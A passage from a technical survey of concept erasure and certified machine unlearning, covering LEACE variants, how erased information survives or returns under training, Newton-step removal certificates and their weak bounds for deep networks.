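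The last three columns show attempts to remove quadratic information too. Quirke and Belrose prove that if the classes have the same mean and covariance matrix, no quadratic predictor, including the product a·b, can beat a constant guess. QLEACE equalizes these by applying a different transformation to each class, which can leave new information about the class in more complex statistics. For instance, pixel values originally fill a box, and each transformation turns that box into a different shape.

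ConvNeXt learned to use such traces, and its description length fell by two-thirds. With both modern architectures, the loss dropped sharply after about 16 epochs and ended lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring", and it also happened with two- and three-layer MLPs on CIFARNet.

ALF-QLEACE avoids adding class information by applying the same projection to every image, but it leaves some quadratic signal behind. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing the directions with the most unequal variances acts like data augmentation. The gradient-based method edits the images directly. It didn't backfire, but it doesn't produce an eraser that can be applied to new images.

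### Erasure while the whole network trains

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image model, with LEACE inserted at layer 9 to erase linear information about the background. They trained all the layers, both before and after LEACE, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird.

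After training, the original linear probe for the background had an AUC of 0.44 at that layer, and a refitted one reached only 0.59. Nonlinear probes had an AUC above 0.98, so the layer still encoded the background, but a linear monitor would have missed it almost entirely. The average features were equal for land and water backgrounds, but their covariance matrices had different orientations, as in the product example. The following layers turned that difference back into a linear signal, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

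This answers the question that Belrose and colleagues left open, at least for one image model. It is less clear how much of the nonlinear signal came from training. Fel and colleagues argue that every ReLU layer carries some nonlinear signal, and that training strengthens it when the eraser is refitted.

They also compared fixed and updated constraints, replacing the eraser with a penalty on the classifier's reliance on the background. When the penalised direction stayed fixed, training moved the background information to another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this movement, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. In a linear model, they show that the new signal grows in proportion to the correlation between the concept and the remaining training errors. An old eraser is therefore most likely to fail when the concept would help with the new task.

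Concepts erased by removing neurons or editing weights can also return after further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), a pruned concept reappeared in the middle and later layers of a small language model after retraining. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on unrelated data could bring back erased content in small networks.

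### What remains within task classes

Erasure can leave a linear signal about the erased concept even when all features are frozen. Suppose a label y and a concept z each take the values 1 and −1 equally often and agree 80% of the time. If the features are (y, z), LEACE replaces them with (y − 0.6z, 0). The first feature now has zero covariance with z across all examples. But among examples with y = 1, it is 0.4 when z = 1 and 1.6 when z = −1, so anyone who knows y can determine z from this feature.

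He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general for binary labels and concepts. Let q be the share of examples with the positive label, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of the erased features with the concept among positive and negative examples. Zero covariance overall requires

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q) · (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · (m₁ − m₀),

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the frequencies of the concept in the two task classes and m₁ and m₀ are the average erased features. If the task and concept are associated and the average features still differ between task classes, the right-hand side isn't zero. At least one task class must then contain a linear signal about the concept.

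On the biographies, a linear classifier recognised women's and men's true professions at different rates, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158. Zero covariance between the features and gender across all the biographies doesn't limit this gap, because it is measured between women and men in the same profession.

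He and colleagues measured the problem on frozen features from chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They also tested a version of LEACE that removes c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance. The table gives the AUCs.

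| Test | Original features | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube within task classes, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube within task classes, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Ordinary LEACE made the diagnosis much harder for a linear probe to predict, but it hid the tube no better than task-conditional LEACE did. Some of the remaining linear signal came from sampling error, because the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they attacked, logistic regression still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two task classes. The unavoidable linear signal was therefore small, and most of the signal the best attacker found was nonlinear.

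The nonlinear signal was even clearer in photographs of faces. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four frozen image models, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. No one had trained the image models to get around the eraser, so Fel and colleagues' nonlinear probes might also have done well without any fine-tuning.

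### What nonlinear erasure methods claim

Erased features hide a concept from every possible predictor only if they are statistically independent of it. In the product example, keeping a and discarding b achieves this, because a alone carries no information about Z.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of features, not just the average, as similar as possible across classes. They report strong results on text benchmarks but describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, claim that their method protects against nonlinear attackers, and they track how much task accuracy falls as erasure proceeds. Accuracy fell less for features from more capable models.

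*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce features independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original features from the encoder's output and the concept label. It proves that if reconstruction is perfect and independence holds for the whole population, no predictor can recover the concept from the encoder's output and all other information is preserved. Keeping a meets both conditions, since b = a·Z. The theorem assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, and it doesn't show that training reaches either condition.

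Tests of these methods need more than a linear probe. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares seven linear and nonlinear erasers on frozen features. Its main results measure leakage only with a linear probe, so it also reports nonlinear probes as a stronger check. Tests should also measure what erasure destroys. When Pont and Garth required the linear probe to perform close to chance, all seven erasers cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 56.5% to 27.9% or less.

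Perfect independence would survive training of the later layers if all the information they receive passes through the eraser. In a transformer, erasing each token's features separately isn't enough. If one token carries a and another carries b, each is independent of Z, but later layers can combine them to recover information about Z. Independence also doesn't hide Z from someone who already knows b, as He et al. point out with an equivalent example.

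Training earlier layers changes the features the eraser was fitted to, which breaks the nonlinear guarantee as well as the linear one. Refitting the eraser would require solving the nonlinear erasure problem again on the new features. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this problem is intractable in general without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form.

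## Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning, unlike concept erasure, removes the influence of particular training examples. A developer may need this when a person withdraws consent for the use of their data, or when the developer discovers that the model learned something dangerous from some documents. Retraining from scratch without those examples would work, but it is very expensive for a large model. Certified methods instead edit the trained model, with a proof that the result is hard to tell apart from a retrained one.

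### What the certificate promises

Training is partly random, so both editing and retraining produce a probability distribution over models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require these two distributions to be close. For every set T of possible models,

P(edited model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ allows for a small exception. Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, and that some test for traces of the deleted data gives a false alarm on 1% of retrained models. The test then flags at most 2.73% of edited models, so it says little about whether the data were ever used.

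Edited weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the model was trained on the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight. That weight is exactly zero if the model was never trained on the example, so even a tiny leftover value reveals that it was.

Differential privacy is a stronger condition than certified unlearning. It requires that adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. A differentially private model needs no editing after a deletion request, but it is usually much less accurate.

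### One Newton step and some noise

Guo and colleagues certify removal for a linear model with the loss

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·hᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ is convex and each feature vector hᵢ has length at most 1. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least λn in every direction. The proof uses this property in steps 1, 4 and 5.

1. Let w\* be the trained weights. Strong convexity means that the loss has only one minimiser, so "the retrained model" is also well defined.
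2. Delete the last example. The gradient of the full loss is zero at w\*, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is −Δ, where Δ is the deleted example's own gradient plus λw\*.
3. Take one Newton step, w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the remaining loss at w\*. For a quadratic loss, this step reaches the retrained weights exactly.
4. For other losses, some gradient remains because the Hessian changes along the way. If ℓ″ changes at a rate of at most γ and each example's gradient has length at most C, the remaining gradient is at most γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖². Strong convexity limits the step to 2C/(λ(n − 1)), so this is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).
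5. Hide the remaining gradient with noise. The developer adds a random term b·w to the loss during the original training. If the edited model has a remaining gradient u, it is the exact solution for a slightly different random vector, b − u. By strong convexity, each such vector gives exactly one model, so if b and b − u are almost equally likely, the edited and retrained models are too.

If the remaining gradient is at most ε′, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = cε′/ε gives the certificate with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4.

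### A one-dimensional example

Suppose every example has the single feature h = 1, and 701 of 1,001 labels are positive. Logistic regression with λ = 0.01 and no noise gives w\* = 0.81040. If we delete one positive example, the loss on the remaining 1,000 has a gradient of 0.30 and a curvature of 223 at w\*. The Newton step therefore lowers the weight by 0.00134, to 0.80906. This differs from the retrained weight by 0.0000003, and the gradient of the loss at this new weight is 0.00007.

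For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the worst-case bound on the remaining gradient is 10, more than 100,000 times the true value. The bound calculated from the actual length of the step is 0.00045. Guo and colleagues also use the actual step in practice, and on handwritten digits the resulting bound was several orders of magnitude tighter than the worst case.

Noise with σ = 0.1 would typically move the trained weight by about 0.0004. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this noise can hide a total remaining gradient of 0.023. The bounds for successive deletions add up, so the noise covers about 50 deletions like the one above before the developer has to retrain. Without the Newton step, the noise would have to hide a gradient of 0.30 for a single deletion, which is too large for σ = 0.1.

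### Heads on frozen features

The same proof certifies a linear head on a frozen extractor if the extractor never saw the deleted data. Retraining everything without that data would then give the same features, so only the head needs editing. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million scene images, with features from a network trained on other images. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the head took about two minutes.

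If the extractor was trained on the deleted data, retraining without that data would also change the features, and the certificate for the head does not cover that change. Suppose an extractor has memorised one person's photograph, so that one of its features is 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. Unlearning can remove the photograph's influence on the head, but anyone with access to the features can still check whether the photograph was in the training data. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both create this problem if someone later asks to delete some of the data used for training.

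Guo and colleagues allow one exception, for an extractor trained with differential privacy. The whole model then has a certificate, with ε and δ each equal to the sum of the extractor's and the head's values. This combination reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

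### Why later fine-tuning can't break a valid certificate

A valid certificate for all the weights survives any later training that doesn't use the deleted data, including full fine-tuning. Let T be the set of models that later training would turn into ones that reproduce a deleted document. The definition holds for every T, so the probability that the edited model ends up reproducing the document is at most e^ε times the probability for a retrained model, plus δ. The same argument works when the later training is random.

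The guarantee therefore survives full fine-tuning if the developer first removes the example from a head on clean frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network on other data. If the developer fine-tunes the whole network on the example before receiving the deletion request, they need a certificate for a deep network.

### Deep networks with added regularisation

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton step to non-convex losses. Without strong convexity, the inverse Hessian can be arbitrarily large and the retrained weights can be far away. They add λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, with λ larger than the Hessian's norm, and keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C during training. To avoid inverting a huge matrix, they estimate the inverse from Hessians on random samples of the retained data. Before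 the error from this estimate, the distance between the edited and retrained weights is at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. The developer then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this bound.

The bound is too weak to show that the Newton step helps. Any two weight vectors of length at most C are within 2C of each other, and the formula gives less than 2C only if λ_min is larger than MC. Zhang, Dong and colleagues set λ_min to zero in their experiments. For their CIFAR-10 network, C was 20, so leaving the model unedited would guarantee a distance of at most 40. The calculated bound fell from 35,078 at λ = 0 to 43.8 at the largest λ they tried, but never below 40. The actual distance stayed between 26.2 and 26.5 and was smallest at the largest λ, where the Newton step is also smallest.

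With a bound of 43.8, a certificate at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 190 in every weight, although the whole weight vector has a length of at most 20. Zhang, Dong and colleagues instead choose noise of 0.001 to 0.01, which preserves accuracy, and report ε between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1. These values guarantee almost nothing, because ε = 100 allows a ratio of probabilities of about 10⁴³ and δ = 1 allows any difference. They also set M by hand, because a valid value is hard to find for a real network.

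The table shows the accuracy of their three models after they deleted 1,000 training examples. The largest, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights.

| Model and data | Deleted examples: original / retrained / edited | Test data: original / retrained / edited |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 98.3% / 97.2% / 97.6% | 97.5% / 97.2% / 97.4% |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 82.7% / 87.8% | 83.0% / 82.4% / 83.0% |
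| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.5% / 93.1% / 93.7% | 93.3% / 93.3% / 92.9% |

Editing barely reduced test accuracy and was over ten times faster than retraining. But on CIFAR-10, the edited model was about as accurate on the deleted images as the original, and 5 points more accurate than the retrained model. Accuracy on the deleted images varied by about 3 points between runs, so this is only suggestive evidence that the edit removed little.

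### Linearised networks and noisy training

Another approach is to train the linearised model, which makes the loss convex again. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for image classification. Its proof assumes strong convexity and limits on the first three derivatives of the loss. The method also works without the original training data, by estimating the Hessian from similar data and adding more noise the more the two datasets differ.

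After Basaran and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, their linearised network was 85.2% accurate on test images. In a separate experiment, a linear layer on frozen ResNet-18 features reached about 77%. When they deleted one whole class, accuracy on that class fell to 5.1%, close to the 4.2% they got using the original data. These certificates are approximate too, because Basaran and colleagues tune the constants in the proof by hand and have to estimate how much the datasets differ.

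The pretrained network around which they linearise serves as the frozen extractor, so it must not have been trained on the deleted data either. The certificate also covers only the linearised model, not the network that ordinary fine-tuning would produce. If fine-tuning is lazy and its weights end up within τ of the linearised solution, both with and without the deleted data, the error that the noise must hide grows by up to 2τ. That can be far too much even when fine-tuning is lazy enough for a theorem about accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, the Newton step missed the retrained weight by 0.0000003, so even τ = 0.001 would be thousands of times larger.

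Noisy-gradient methods continue training the original model on the retained data instead of calculating the retrained weights. The developer adds random noise at each step and limits the size of the gradients or weights. After enough steps, the noise hides whether training started from the original model or a retrained one. According to the *SoK* survey by Zhang and colleagues, recent versions use special gradient operations to avoid assuming a smooth loss, which makes them easier to apply to large non-convex models.

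Independent noise added to every weight can become harder to tolerate as models grow, because the length of the noise vector increases with the square root of the number of weights. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the length is 3.3 for ResNet-18 and 84 for a model with 7 billion weights. The longer vector may not do more damage, since many directions barely affect the output, but a developer would have to test this. According to the survey, most unlearning methods for large language models have no certificate.

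### When matching outputs hide different features

Without a certificate, researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the edited model's outputs with those of a retrained model. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that outputs that match can stop matching after a single training step on the head.

Suppose that the two models give exactly the same outputs on N labelled examples but have different features, h for the retrained model and k for the edited one. Now take one gradient step of size η on each model's head, using example i. Since the outputs are the same, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, gᵢ, is the same for both models. The step changes the output on example j by −η·gᵢ·(hᵢ·hⱼ) in the retrained model and by −η·gᵢ·(kᵢ·kⱼ) in the edited one. The gap between their outputs is therefore

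η · ‖gᵢ‖ · |hᵢ·hⱼ − kᵢ·kⱼ|.

If every gᵢ is nonzero, the models respond identically to all such steps only if all these inner products match.

For example, suppose the retrained model has features (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two inputs, while the edited model has features (1, 0) for both. Both models have head (1, 1), so they output 1 on each input. If a step on the first input raises its output to 1.1, the second output stays at 1 in the retrained model but rises to 1.1 in the edited one.

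Rotating all the features together preserves their inner products, so a rotation that would ruin a frozen probe does no harm here. The theorem covers one step on the head. For a small step on all the weights, the same calculation applies with the full NTK replacing the inner products, so differences in the earlier layers could add to the gap or cancel it.

The result is consistent with the argument about later fine-tuning, because matching outputs is a weaker condition than having statistically indistinguishable weights. Dolgova and colleagues note that Neel and colleagues drew this distinction for convex models in 2021.

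### Deletion can require new features

Dolgova and colleagues also construct a small network in which unlearning requires a feature that the original network never learned. One input, a shortcut, predicts the label in all the data. The product of two other inputs predicts the label in the retained data and the opposite label in the deleted data, with the sizes chosen so that the two effects cancel. The original network therefore learns only the shortcut. After deletion the effects no longer cancel, and the retrained network learns mainly the product.

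This happens even when the deleted data are an arbitrarily small share of the total. In Guo and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, strong convexity guarantees that deleting one example changes the weights only slightly. The construction shows why a Newton step from the original weights may not lead to the retrained model when features can change. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted data, eventually reaches the right balance of features in this network but can take nearly as long as retraining.

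They then tested eight uncertified methods on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, after deleting 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Most did well on standard unlearning tests. They froze each resulting model's features and trained a new head to recognise types of flower. The feature gap in the table measures how much of the retrained models' feature structure was missing on the flower images.

| Model | Feature gap | Accuracy on flowers |
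|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Influence unlearning did best here because it hardly changed the original features, which is a problem if the aim is to forget. In a second test, the researchers trained new heads on the retained data plus half of the deleted images. Influence unlearning then behaved like the original model, whose features make the deleted classes easy to relearn. Among the other methods, those with a larger feature mismatch differed more from the retrained model, although their accuracy on deleted images could be too high or too low.

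To test whether the mismatch caused these differences, they added the missing features to the SalUn model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. That is good evidence for the proposed cause, but all these tests froze the features and trained only a new head, so they don't show how the models would behave under full fine-tuning.

### Does unlearned knowledge return in language models?

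Further training can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost, as it did with pruned and erased concepts in small models. The *SoK* survey warns that seemingly forgotten content can be recovered or reproduced by accident. The evidence doesn't establish how often ordinary fine-tuning restores such knowledge in large models.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harsher test, searching for small weight changes that would restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several text-classification tasks, using data altered to make it harder to learn from, and then applied three uncertified unlearning methods to three of the tasks. One task seemed forgotten at first, but modest weight changes restored it. On another, each of the three methods raised accuracy from 76% to about 80%, while a model retrained without the task scored 66%.

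A search for the most damaging weight change tests the worst case, and ordinary fine-tuning may move the weights just as far without restoring any of the removed knowledge. The results also depended on the unlearning method. When the researchers removed a whole class from an image classifier, similar searches largely reversed unlearning done by gradient ascent or influence-function updates. Unlearning by fine-tuning on the retained data was much more robust, and the model stayed close to the retrained model under moderate weight changes. The researchers also prove a limit on how much knowledge small weight changes can recover from a model with certified unlearning.

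Even a perfect certificate covers only the removal of specific training examples, and doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the information in them. If a language model was trained on a hundred documents containing a dangerous fact and the developer deletes one, a model retrained without that document would probably still reproduce the fact, and the edited model may too. Later fine-tuning data could also reintroduce it. To remove the fact, the developer would have to find and delete every document that states it or from which the model could infer it.
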